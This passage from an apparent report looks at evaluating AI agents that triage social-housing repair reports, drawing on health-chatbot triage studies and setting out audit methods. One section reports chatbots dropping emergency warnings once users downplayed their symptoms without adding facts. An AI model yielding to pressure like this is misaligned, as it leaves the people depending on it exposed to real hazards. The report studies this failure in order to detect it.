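The prompt in the ChatGPT Health study restricted the chatbot to the information in the message and required it to pick a lettered answer even if it would normally ask questions first. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, by David Fraile Navarro and colleagues, examines how much these restrictions affected the result.

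The 6.4-point gain from natural conversation came from their first experiment, which used new cases that AI had written under a doctor's direction. Their second used the original 60 vignettes and changed the format in smaller steps. They tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This time, natural wording with a free-text answer did slightly worse than the original prompt.

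| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct overall | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original restrictions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The last column covers the asthma and diabetes vignettes that produced the original 51.6%. The 50% rate for free text is weak confirmation of that figure, because none of those answers told the patient to stay at home or wait for weeks. They typically said to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. Two AI judges converted the answers to letters and classed this advice as "within 24–48 hours", one level too low. When the models had to answer the same messages with a letter, they chose the emergency department much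 more often.

The experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues shows that the same models can score anywhere from 17% to 50% on the same cases, depending on the format. Since each format produced fresh answers, they couldn't separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it. The experiment doesn't show that the true rate fell from 51.6% to 16.7%, because they could not test ChatGPT Health itself and ran only one of the 16 versions of each vignette. On that version, ChatGPT Health had missed one emergency in four.

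Requiring models to answer with a multiple-choice letter doesn't always help. In the first experiment, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma case in all 25 free-text answers but chose the correct letter in only 4 of 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in all 25 free-text answers and in none of its letter answers, while the two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

One case, the asthma vignette, remained difficult in every format. When it described symptoms without measurements, the six models sent the patient to the emergency department in no more than a third of their answers. The doctor who audited a sample for the researchers disagreed with the original panel and thought same-day care was appropriate for this patient. This suggests that some "misses" reflect disagreement between doctors, though one doctor's view of a few answers isn't enough to overturn the panel's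 label.

Choosing from fixed categories is less artificial for a repairs agent than for a health chatbot. A chatbot can reasonably tell someone to go to hospital if a symptom returns, but a repairs agent eventually has to enter a priority in the landlord's booking system, because advice such as "ring back if the leak reaches the light" doesn't send anyone to the flat.

### When the message contains every fact

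Chatbots missed far fewer emergencies in a test that gave them all the relevant information. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric vignettes at four levels of urgency. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes and a consultant psychiatrist checked them. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each into a message, typically more than 500 words long, from the patient or someone close to them.

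The 15 chatbots, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The rate rose to 8.1% when the researchers used labels from a separate group of clinicians. In all 23 misses, the chatbot recommended an assessment within 24–48 hours. The chatbots often justified this by saying that the patient wasn't actively suicidal or violent, much as ChatGPT Health had noted that the asthma patient could speak in full sentences.

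Of the chatbots' wrong answers, 97% rated the case as more urgent than it was. For cases that needed assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the right one of four urgency levels only 19.6% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

Each chatbot also stated its confidence, which was high for all 23 missed emergencies. But confidence was high for 95.6% of all rated answers, so it was almost no help in identifying errors. A landlord whose staff see only the reports an agent marks as uncertain could miss the same kind of error.

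The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency and differed mainly in where they set the cut-offs between levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Weilnhammer and colleagues then adjusted each chatbot's levels using its earlier answers, which improved accuracy on reworded versions of the same cases without causing more missed emergencies. An overcautious repairs agent might also need different cut-offs rather than a different model, though nobody has shown that such adjustments work on new cases.

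Changing the prompt made little difference. The chatbots recognised 94.4% of emergencies with the triage instructions, and 96.2% when the researchers removed those instructions and asked only for a one-sentence recommendation. The difference was probably small because the messages were long and complete, whereas a tenant who writes "back bedroom smells musty" gives an agent much less information.

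### When facts are missing

*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested this harder situation by revealing each case in stages. At each stage, the correct response was to ask for more information, advise self-care, or recommend either non-urgent or urgent care. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to help build the cases from existing medical conversations and questions, and people reviewed the cases it flagged as doubtful. The study tested 11 models on 269 stages from 123 cases.

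The models asked for information in only 19.0% of the cases where that was the right response. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment before finding out whether it was safe to wait. A repairs agent would make a similar mistake if it booked a decorator for the musty bedroom without asking who sleeps there.

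The instruction had mixed effects on safety, as these five models show.

| Model | Urgent cases missed, without and with the instruction | False urgent alarms, without and with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7%, 9.8% | 18.3%, 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6%, 13.7% | 10.1%, 8.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7%, 23.5% | 14.2%, 8.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9%, 19.6% | 20.2%, 6.4% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model | 86.3%, 56.9% | 1.8%, 0.5% |

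With the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best overall score of the 11 models, but it missed more urgent cases than without the instruction. A landlord comparing agents by overall score alone could therefore choose one that had become less safe. The specialist medical model did worst on urgent cases, so a product sold as a "housing AI" wouldn't necessarily be safer than a general one.

Models did better once they had all the facts. On the half of the test cases that Hua and colleagues published, average accuracy with the instruction was 73.9% at the final stage and 58.4% across all stages. Models handled every stage correctly in 34.9% of cases.

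The test didn't check whether a model sticks to its own earlier mistake, because at each stage the model saw everything the patient had disclosed so far in a single message, without its previous replies. A repairs agent that has already called some mould "significant" might be slower to react when the parent adds that the baby now has "a bit of a chest".

The study's methods may also have affected the scores. The researchers limited each answer to about 225 words, which may have cut off questions that came at the end. They used GPT-5.5 to sort the answers into the four actions. In a sample of 120 answers, one human reviewer agreed with its sorting 95% of the time and another 85%.

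### Newer models and different definitions

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in July 2026 for *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. They put 150 patient-style questions about breathing and lung problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, and let the models answer in their own words. Respiratory doctors judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

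Fifty of the questions described emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 8% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The researchers asked every question twice, about ten days apart. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers to 94.0% of the questions, compared with 84.7% for Grok 4.1. A repair triage agent with similar inconsistency could assign different priorities to the same leak if two tenants reported it a week apart.

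None of these tests includes the strongest models available in December 2026, which may do considerably better. But newer models weren't always safer in the psychiatric test. When Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer models from the same family, the share of emergencies the newer model recognised ranged from 3.6 percentage points lower to 7.1 points higher.

The published miss rates aren't directly comparable because the tests gave the models different information and counted different things as a success.

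| Test | What the model received | What counted as recognising an emergency | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | An organised summary, half the time with measurements | Choosing the letter for the emergency department | 51.6% |
| 15 psychiatric chatbots | A long message with every relevant fact | Choosing immediate assessment | 5.5% |
| 11 models in stages, no instruction | Only what the patient had disclosed so far | Recommending same-day or emergency care | 5.9% to 86.3% |
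| Three models on breathing and lung problems | A patient's question | Advice that doctors judged urgent enough | 8% to 22% |

For example, an answer such as "get seen today" could count as a success in the staged test but would be a miss in the ChatGPT Health test. When the vignettes left out measurements, ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95.3% of the home-care cases, compared with 34.4% when they were included, but it missed slightly fewer emergencies. By contrast, Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, another medical AI tool, missed 25% of emergencies on the same vignettes without measurements and none with them.

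### What carries over to repair reports

The health tests suggest that an agent will make its most dangerous misses on reports that describe a worsening problem without an obvious danger sign. An agent that recognises a smell of gas every time could still misjudge a boiler that keeps cutting out, or mould that has spread behind a cot. An agent will probably do much better in a supplier's demonstration that uses only sparking sockets and burst pipes than it will on ordinary messages.

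These results also suggest that landlords can't leave the agent to decide whether to ask questions. Even when told to be safe, the 11 models asked for missing information in only a third of the stages that called for it. This fits what Bean and colleagues found with members of the public, and it supports using the fixed questions described earlier rather than a general instruction to be careful.

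Repair triage also involves a trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms, but chatbots may not be as cautious about repairs as they were about mental health. Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that the chatbots they tested tended to over-triage because their training data included stories about mental health crises, or because developers had trained them to be careful about a subject in the news. Developers have had much less reason to make a model cautious about a loose stair rail, so a model that over-triages psychiatric patients could still under-escalate repair reports.

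### What doesn't carry over

Most emergencies in the health tests could become critical within hours, while mould can damage health over months. Each report may look minor, and the danger may become clear only when someone reads several together. Even the staged test revealed each case in at most three steps, so it can't show whether an agent would connect a complaint about condensation last winter with a child's cough this autumn.

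Correct answers are also less firmly established in housing than in health. Ramaswamy and colleagues could draw on medical guidelines for each illness, whereas MHCLG's definition of a mould emergency conflicts with its own scenarios. Even in health, two clinicians rating the same psychiatric vignette chose the same level only 63% of the time on average.

In the psychiatric test, every missed emergency still came with advice to be seen within 24–48 hours. A repairs agent that places an emergency one category too low can cause a much longer delay, because the landlord may then take ten working days just to investigate.

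Patients can also ignore a chatbot and go to hospital, but tenants usually can't arrange an electrician themselves. They depend on the landlord, which may fail to act even when the report is categorised correctly. The Housing Ombudsman's *Severe maladministration publication May 2025* (2025) has separate sections for emergencies that landlords may have missed and for those they recognised but were slow to deal with. A test modelled on the health studies would measure only missed emergencies.

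A landlord pays for every emergency visit its agent requests, whereas the company behind a health chatbot doesn't normally pay for the ambulance. The landlord also chooses the agent's instructions, and official guidance can encourage restraint. Northern Ireland's Department for Communities, for example, tells housing associations to classify only genuine emergencies as emergencies and to take tenants' circumstances into account. If an agent's prompt included only the first instruction, the agent might become too reluctant to escalate.

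Tenants couldn't see such a change, and the landlord might welcome the fall in call-outs without checking why it happened. Fear of breaking the law can push landlords the other way, as it did in Verian's study. The health tests can't show which pressure would be stronger, because none tested a chatbot whose operator had to pay for the response.

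## Measuring missed hazards in a repairs service

Nobody has published miss rates for repairs, so a landlord has to measure how often its own agent misses hazards. Overall accuracy can hide missed emergencies, as it did in the health tests. The table shows how a hypothetical agent, much weaker than the one in the earlier monthly example, sorted 1,000 reports.

| Correct level | Agent chose emergency | Agent chose significant | Agent chose out of scope | Total |
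|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Significant | 4 | 56 | 20 | 80 |
| Out of scope | 2 | 28 | 870 | 900 |

The agent missed 14 of the 20 emergencies. Its supplier could still truthfully advertise 93% accuracy, because the agent chose the right level for 932 reports.

### Five measures

| Measure | Formula | Result for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Under-escalation rate | Emergencies given a lower level ÷ all true emergencies | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% |
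| Severe under-escalation rate | Emergencies given a level two or more too low ÷ all true emergencies | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% |
| Over-escalation rate | Reports given too high a level ÷ all reports that weren't emergencies | 34 ÷ 980 = 3.5% |
| Signed error | Sum of (level given − correct level) ÷ number of reports | −4 ÷ 1,000 = −0.004 |
| Time to human contact | Time a person first responds − time of the first message describing the hazard | Needs timestamps |

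With only three levels, a severe error means marking an emergency out of scope.

Signed error counts out of scope as 0, significant as 1 and emergency as 2, so a negative result means the agent's levels are too low on average. Here it is almost zero because false alarms cancel out the misses. For the 20 emergencies alone it is −1, one level too low, so the landlord should calculate it separately for each correct level. The psychiatric chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested averaged +0.47 of a level, which alone would not show that they had missed any emergencies.

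Averages can also hide slow responses. If 190 emergencies reach a person within 20 minutes and the 10 missed ones wait nine days, the median is still under 20 minutes. A more useful measure is the share of all true emergencies that reached a person within the target time, counting the missed ones as failures.

Scores averaged across categories can also hide missed emergencies. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested six language models on 300 patient messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average score across the four categories, but it recognised only 87% of the messages that needed urgent or emergency care. GPT-4o-mini scored lower overall but recognised 98%.

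### Where the test cases come from

A landlord can test an agent before launch with written scenarios, starting with the 37 in MHCLG's triage guidance. These describe each problem from the landlord's side, with the important facts already collected, so someone has to rewrite them as messages from tenants. In one scenario, a window in a high-rise flat won't close securely and a baby and a young child live there, which makes it an emergency. The tenant might write only "bedroom window won't shut, it's freezing in here". A tenant in another MHCLG scenario, who has asthma and a broken window handle, could send the same message, but that case is a significant cold hazard. To tell the two apart, the agent has to ask which floor the flat is on and who lives there.

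The Housing Ombudsman's decisions are a better source of ordinary wording and long repair histories. Each vignette should end with the message the landlord had at the time, because labellers who know that a ceiling later collapsed will probably find the first report of a leak more alarming.

The government's *Housing Health and Safety Rating System (HHSRS)* case studies, which assessors use to check their own scoring, are another source of labelled cases. They explain how likely each hazard is to cause harm and how serious the harm could be. The scores assume a notional occupant, so the landlord would need to add a household to each case and relabel it.

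The test also needs plenty of harmless reports, since an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by escalating everything. And it needs cases of carbon monoxide, which the triage guidance leaves out.

### Who decides the correct answer

Several qualified people should label each vignette without seeing one another's answers. A surveyor, an electrician, a gas engineer and someone with health training would notice different dangers. At least one of them should have no responsibility for the repairs budget.

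Raw agreement between two assessors can be misleading when faults are rare. For the English Housing Survey's *Findings from the 2014-15 Surveyor Variability Study*, a second surveyor revisited 303 homes. The two surveyors gave the same answer about faults in the wall structure in 92.1% of homes, mostly because neither found any. At least one surveyor found a fault in 25 homes, but they agreed on only one of those homes.

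Kappa is a statistic that allows for this by removing the agreement expected by chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.04 for wall faults and 0.12 for damp, even though the surveyors agreed about damp in 92.7% of homes. Some conditions may have changed between the visits. The English Housing Survey also warns that kappa is unreliable when nearly all the answers are the same, and it did not consider either result a concern. A landlord should therefore publish the full table of answers along with kappa and the percentage agreement.

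These results suggest that two trained surveyors can disagree about damp in the same home, so an agent's "miss" may be only a difference of opinion. That is a serious objection to any single miss rate for mould. It applies much less to a smell of gas or exposed live wiring, where the guidance leaves little room for disagreement.

The best response is to record the disagreement. Weilnhammer and colleagues collected five to eight ratings for each vignette and called it "clear" if at least 75% of them matched. If at most one rating fell outside two neighbouring levels, they called it an "edge" case and accepted either level as correct. There were 62 clear vignettes, 48 edge cases and two that were neither. A landlord could do the same and report misses on clear emergencies separately. If five of eight labellers called a mould case an emergency and three called it significant, an agent that chose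 "significant" would not have made a clear error. But managers would know that their staff need a rule for such cases.

Labellers who discuss each case until they agree can't measure how often they disagreed unless they save their original answers. Zhou and Li's two reviewers settled their differences this way and kept no usable records of their separate labels, so the study can't report a disagreement rate. The reviewers started from labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed 38% of them, which shows the danger of letting a model write the answers.

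### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two vignettes that differ in one fact. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008) used matched pairs to test human call handlers. Trained callers posing as patients rang 17 Dutch out-of-hours medical centres 357 times, and no centre detected them. Six of the seven cases formed three pairs, and the caller gave the fact that mattered only if the call handler asked for it.

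| Case | Hidden fact | Correct advice without it | Correct advice with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a nosebleed | Several new bruises | 96% | 2% |
| Adult with a fever | Antimalarial tablets taken irregularly | 94% | 22% |
| Child who has vomited | A head injury that afternoon | 96% | 2% |

The handlers looked excellent on the harmless versions because they told nearly everyone to manage at home. They asked only 21% of the questions that a panel of doctors considered essential.

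A pair should therefore count as correct only if the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always gives the same answer would score 50% on individual cases but 0% on pairs. Some repair pairs can come directly from MHCLG's reasoning. Others should change a detail that does not affect the danger.

| Shared report | Change | Should the level change? |
|---|---|---|
| Slipped roof tiles above a front door | A chimney pot is loose too | Yes, MHCLG says significant may become emergency |
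| Downpipe drips onto the path to the bins | Freezing weather is forecast | Yes, it could come into scope, and labellers would choose the level |
| High-rise window won't lock | Two adults live there instead of a baby and a young child | Probably, from emergency to significant |
| Brown socket that smells hot | The tenant writes in lower case with spelling mistakes | No |

Someone needs to check that each rewording keeps the facts the same, since Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't be sure of this for their own rewrites. Real messages, with names and addresses removed, are a good source of spelling mistakes and slang. For other languages, the landlord should ask people who speak them to write the reports from scratch, because a machine translation of a tidy English vignette will probably be just as tidy.

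The Danish study *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description* links unusual descriptions to under-triage by human call handlers at an out-of-hours service in the Copenhagen region.

### Simulated tenants

To test whether an agent asks good questions, the landlord can have another language model play the tenant, because a fixed message can't test this. The model receives a list of facts and an opening message, and reveals each fact only if the agent asks about it. *ELICITED* (2026), a benchmark built from hospital records, separates what is visible at the start, what the patient can reveal and what nobody could know until later. In the window case, these might be the cold bedroom, the toddler and the rotten frame that a joiner will find.

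The benchmark also records when each fact came up in the conversation. This distinguishes an agent that doesn't ask about the toddler from one that hears about the toddler and still chooses the wrong level. The two failures need different remedies, and both happened in the Dutch study. In six calls, a doctor rang back a feverish "patient" who had mentioned the antimalarial tablets. In four of those calls, the doctor still advised the patient to stay at home.

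The landlord should also check what the agent records when it hasn't established a fact. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), a small study of 16 interviews with simulated patients, clinicians left 50% of the fields on a form unclear or unaddressed, while a language model left 22%. If a repairs agent enters "no children" without asking, that entry is an error even if the tenant has no children.

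Some simulated tenants should play the problem down. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots on WhatsApp this way, over more than 5,000 conversation turns. The chatbots recognised emergencies early on, then withdrew the warning when the user made light of the symptoms without adding new facts. For example, a chatbot accepted that reduced movements from a baby at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal" after the user reasoned that babies sleep a lot. The researchers work for the organisations behind the chatbots and the testing tool, so they have an interest in showing that such tests are needed. But a landlord could easily check for the same failure by having a simulated tenant report a hot socket and then write, "It's probably nothing, I can't take tomorrow off," and counting how often the agent lowers the priority.

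Simulated users are easier for agents to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators were too cooperative, which made agents look more successful than they were with people. More capable models did not necessarily simulate users more realistically. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. They were particularly poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap widened with age.

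A reviewer should therefore read a sample of the conversations. *VeriSim* (2026) includes a checklist for identifying whether a simulated patient invented a symptom, claimed something impossible or revealed information only a doctor would have. A simulated tenant who volunteers that "the flue may be blocked" would fail a similar check. Before launch, the landlord should also pay real tenants to try the agent, including older people and people who don't write in English.

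### The hidden set and the rule of three

The supplier will probably use some vignettes to improve the agent, so the landlord needs others that the supplier never sees. MHCLG's scenarios are public, so the landlord would have to change them substantially before using them as hidden cases. Hua and colleagues split their test cases into a public half and a restricted half, with about 135 stages to score in each and almost the same mix of correct answers. If an agent does much better on the cases its supplier has seen, the supplier may have tuned it to them, but a small gap between sets of that size proves little. The landlord also has to replace a hidden case once the supplier has learned why the agent failed it.

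An agent that catches every emergency in a test may still miss some in use. If it misses a share r of emergencies, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An agent that catches 300 emergencies out of 300 could therefore still have a miss rate of about 1%. In the earlier example of 200 urgent reports a month, it would miss about two hazards a month.

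Smaller tests leave far more doubt. An agent that got all 17 of MHCLG's emergency scenarios right could still miss about 16% of similar cases. Four of the language models Zhou and Li tested made no severe errors on 26 emergencies. The study gives a confidence interval from 0% to 0%, but only because Zhou and Li calculated it by resampling the same 26 error-free results. The true rate could be as high as about 11%, and they warn against treating the zero as a guarantee of safety.

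The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. Thirty emergencies with ten wordings each provide less evidence than 300 different emergencies, because an agent that misunderstands one emergency is likely to fail on several of its wordings.

### Finding misses after launch

Once the agent is in use, staff soon discover its false alarms because they respond to them, but its misses are harder to find. In the earlier month of 10,000 reports, the agent's 10 misses were among the 8,830 reports it didn't escalate. If auditors checked a random 500 of these, they would find an average of about 0.6 misses. They would find none 56% of the time, which would put their estimate of total misses at zero. Finding one would put it at about 18, nearly double the true number.

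The auditor should ring the tenant, ask the fixed questions and arrange a visit if the answers are worrying. Reading the conversations is not enough, because the transcript may not mention a baby if the agent never asked about one. The calls should start within days, because tenants may still be living with the hazards the agent missed.

Auditors will find more misses if they concentrate on risky reports. Suppose that 830 of the unescalated reports have a warning sign, such as water near electrics, a young child or an earlier report of the same fault, and that these 830 include nine of the 10 misses. The auditors check 300 of these and 200 of the other unescalated reports, and find three misses.

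| Group | Reports | Audited | Reports each audit represents | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 830 | 300 | 2.8 | 3 | 8.3 |
| No warning sign | 8,000 | 200 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Each audited report has to count for the number of reports it represents. The auditors deliberately looked where misses were likely, so scaling up their three misses in 500 audits without these weights would give an estimate of 53 in total. The weighted estimate is 8.3. The agent escalated 190 urgent reports, so the estimated under-escalation rate is 8.3 ÷ (190 + 8.3), or about 4%, close to the true 5%.

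In this example, the variance of the estimate is about a third of what a random audit would give. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a similar gain in a simulated search for rare paragraphs about wages in interview notes. Shifting the audit too far toward risky reports can erase this gain. If the auditors checked 450 risky reports and only 50 others, they would expect to find about five misses instead of three, but the estimate would be no more precise than a random audit's. Even with the original split, a single miss in the low-risk group would add 40 to the estimate, so it is better to combine several months of results before judging a trend.

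An agent can be confident and wrong, so low confidence shouldn't be the only warning sign. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends dividing cases into groups, partly because this protects the estimate when the risk scores are poor.

Auditors make mistakes too, and false alarms do the most damage when real misses are rare. If they wrongly called 1% of properly routine reports missed hazards, a full audit of the 8,830 would produce about 88 false misses alongside the 10 real ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which deals with rule-breaking content online, uses a standard correction:

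True share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The correction works only if the landlord knows the auditors' false-alarm rate very precisely. In this example, using 0.9% instead of 1% would double the estimated number of misses. It is safer to have a second person confirm every apparent miss, preferably by visiting the home.

### Later signs of a miss

Some missed hazards come to light without an audit. In *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) checked whether the patients in 98,946 calls to the NHS 111 advice line went to an emergency department or were admitted to hospital in the next 24 hours. Landlords can't see hospital records, but they can check what happened later at the address in each routine report.

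| Later sign | What it may show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat report | The original danger is still there | Some tenants give up and never report it again |
| Higher priority from staff or a contractor | Someone saw what the agent had missed | The fault may have got worse since the report |
| Complaint | The landlord overlooked a fact about the household | It may arrive months later, and many tenants never complain |
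| Inspection finding | The home has a hazard the tenant described only vaguely | It covers only the homes that someone inspects |

Electrical inspections are particularly useful because landlords must have them done at least every five years and the electrician grades each fault. Code C1 means danger is present. If an electrician records a C1 a month after the agent classed a flickering light in the same flat as routine, someone should read the original conversation.

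Later signs of a missed hazard, such as a repeat report, can't give a miss rate on their own, because they don't capture hazards that nobody reports again. They are best used to choose which reports to audit. The landlord should also audit some reports with no later sign, to find misses that would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Results for different groups of tenants

An agent could miss 5% of emergencies overall but 30% of those that tenants report in Bangla. The landlord should break the results down by language, disability and channel, such as phone or WhatsApp. It should also show combinations of these where it can, since a language group may appear to get worse results only because its members mostly use the phone line. It should report tenants whose language or disability is missing from the records as a separate group.

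Live reports will rarely be enough to measure the miss rate for each language and channel. If 5% of the 200 urgent reports each month were in Bangla, there would be only 10, and even if the agent caught all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. Collecting 300 would take two and a half years. In the meantime, the landlord can test the agent with the same vignettes in each language and on each channel. Results for small groups should be given as counts, such as "1 missed of 10", because "10%" makes the result look more certain than it is.

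### Comparing the agent with human call handlers

A landlord can't judge a 5% miss rate without knowing how many hazards its staff miss. Human performance varies widely. The Dutch handlers underestimated the urgency of 41% of calls. In the Danish study *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, 24 physicians assessed 1,294 randomly chosen recordings. They found clinically relevant under-triage in 7.3% of calls handled by GPs and 3.7% of those handled by nurses using decision software. The nurses over-triaged more often than the GPs. These percentages are shares of calls, not of emergencies, so they can't be compared with the agent's 5%.

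To compare staff and the agent fairly, the landlord should test them on the same cases. Comparing live results would be unfair to staff if the agent passes them the hardest reports. The landlord could have the same undercover callers ring both, as Derkx and colleagues did with the medical centres, and cancel any visit before a contractor sets out. It should also count callers who hang up before anyone answers, because any hazards they meant to report are missed too.

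The agent may do better than the contact centre, but that is a low standard if the staff ask only a fifth of the essential questions. The landlord should also test the agent and staff working together, since staff might correct some of the agent's errors or come to trust it too much.

### Who should see the results

The supplier shouldn't assess its own product, and a manager whose budget pays for call-outs shouldn't choose which reports to audit. Both have a reason to prefer a low miss count, and the easiest way to lower it is to audit fewer reports. Anyone who publishes a miss count should therefore state alongside it how many reports the auditors checked and how they chose them.

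The landlord's board needs these figures because it can pause the agent or pay for more staff. A tenants' panel should see them too, with personal details removed. Contact-centre staff need the cases more than the rates, because someone who has read conversations in which the agent booked a heating engineer for a family with headaches is more likely to catch the next such case.

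## Training an agent to miss fewer hazards

A landlord can use the missed hazards that auditors find to improve its agent as well as measure its performance. The landlord or its supplier can change the rules around the model, the prompt, or the model itself. Most of these methods need example reports labelled with the correct urgency, and the urgency in a landlord's own repair records is often wrong.

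### Why past priority codes make poor labels

A label is the answer a model learns to give for an example. A large landlord may hold hundreds of thousands of old repair reports, each with a priority code that could serve as a label. But the code records what a call handler decided that day, which doesn't always match how dangerous the fault was, so a model trained on the codes learns to repeat the handlers' mistakes.

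*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) scored models by how often they agreed with the urgency levels that emergency nurses had assigned. It acknowledges a similar limit: the nurses' levels are not a perfect standard, and the aim was to reproduce routine decisions rather than establish the correct ones. That would be a poor aim for a landlord whose routine decisions missed hazards.

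The codes are probably least reliable for damp. The Housing Ombudsman's *Lambeth Council (202221633)* quotes a 2021 repairs handbook that told tenants they could "greatly reduce condensation" with simple precautions, and to get in touch if they still couldn't remove the mould. A call handler following that advice could send a tenant away without asking about anyone's health. The Ombudsman's 2021 report on damp covered 410 complaints about 142 landlords and found maladministration in 56% of them, according to Local Government Lawyer. The report told landlords to stop blaming damp solely on tenants' lifestyles, according to Eichler (2022), in *Housing Ombudsman calls for ‘zero-tolerance approach’ to mould*, so codes from before then may be especially misleading.

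The record below is invented, but its 28-day limit is one of those in Lambeth's handbook.

| Field | Original record | Corrected record |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "Mould's back in the bedroom, I wiped it like you said" | The same |
| Household | Blank | A three-year-old sleeps there and was already coughing |
| Cause | "Condensation, lifestyle" | Broken extractor fan |
| Reply to the message | Send a condensation leaflet | Ask who sleeps there and whether anyone is ill |
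| Priority | Routine, 28 working days | Emergency, once the tenant has answered |

The message doesn't mention a child, so the correction needs two labels, one that teaches the model to ask the question and one that teaches it to act on the answer. If the landlord replaced "routine" with "emergency", the model would learn to treat any returning mould as an emergency.

### Correcting the labels

The later signs that help auditors find missed hazards, such as repeat reports and inspection findings, can also show which old priority codes to check. Property118's *Housing Ombudsman warns social landlords over window disrepair* describes a resident whose windows were found to be "shocking" at an inspection but whose case remained unresolved for two years. Comparing inspection notes with priority codes could reveal cases like this.

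Those signs shouldn't decide the label by themselves. As with test vignettes, qualified people should choose it before they see what happened next, considering what the landlord could have learned by asking. They should also review some records with no later sign of trouble. Otherwise nearly every correction will raise the urgency, and the model will learn to escalate too much.

Reviewers can't correct every record. In the Housing Ombudsman's *London Borough of Lewisham (202432454)*, the landlord had kept incomplete repair records and had not considered the resident's vulnerabilities. If nobody recorded who lived in a home, reviewers can't recover the right label from the file. A model trained on many such records might learn that the household makes no difference. Landlords should leave these records out of the training data, or ring the tenant if the report is recent.

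### Fixed rules and written instructions

The simplest improvement is to add the fixed rules described earlier, using ordinary software that the model can't override. These rules need a list of dangers but no training data. But a rule about gas fails if the model doesn't record "funny eggy smell" as possible gas, so the landlord has to test that step separately.

The landlord can also put its policy in the prompt, including how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tried this on the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test. They told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind that service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

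Other models followed the instruction less closely. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their behavior when they used little or no reasoning. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction, but by less than instructed.

Small changes in wording can also make an instruction fail. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models on the records of 768 patients, stating the cost of each error in three equivalent ways. A combination of model and wording passed if the model flagged more patients as high risk when the cost of a miss rose, and fewer when the cost of a false alarm rose. Only two of the 12 combinations passed. Under one wording, Qwen-2.5-32B became less likely to flag patients as the stated cost of a miss rose. These models answered in one word without reasoning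 first, so current agents should do better, but a landlord can run the same check by varying the stated cost and the wording of the instruction.

An instruction that reduces missed hazards can still produce too many alerts. With the short safety instruction that Hua and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 missed the smallest share of urgent cases, but its overall over-triage rate was 39.4%. Gemini Pro's over-triage rate was only 11.2%, but its under-triage rate was 42.8%. Similarly, no model in *AcuityBench* (2026) had both the lowest under-triage and the lowest over-triage. The balance between misses and false alarms therefore depends on the choice of model as well as the prompt.

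### Examples in a prompt compared with a trained classifier

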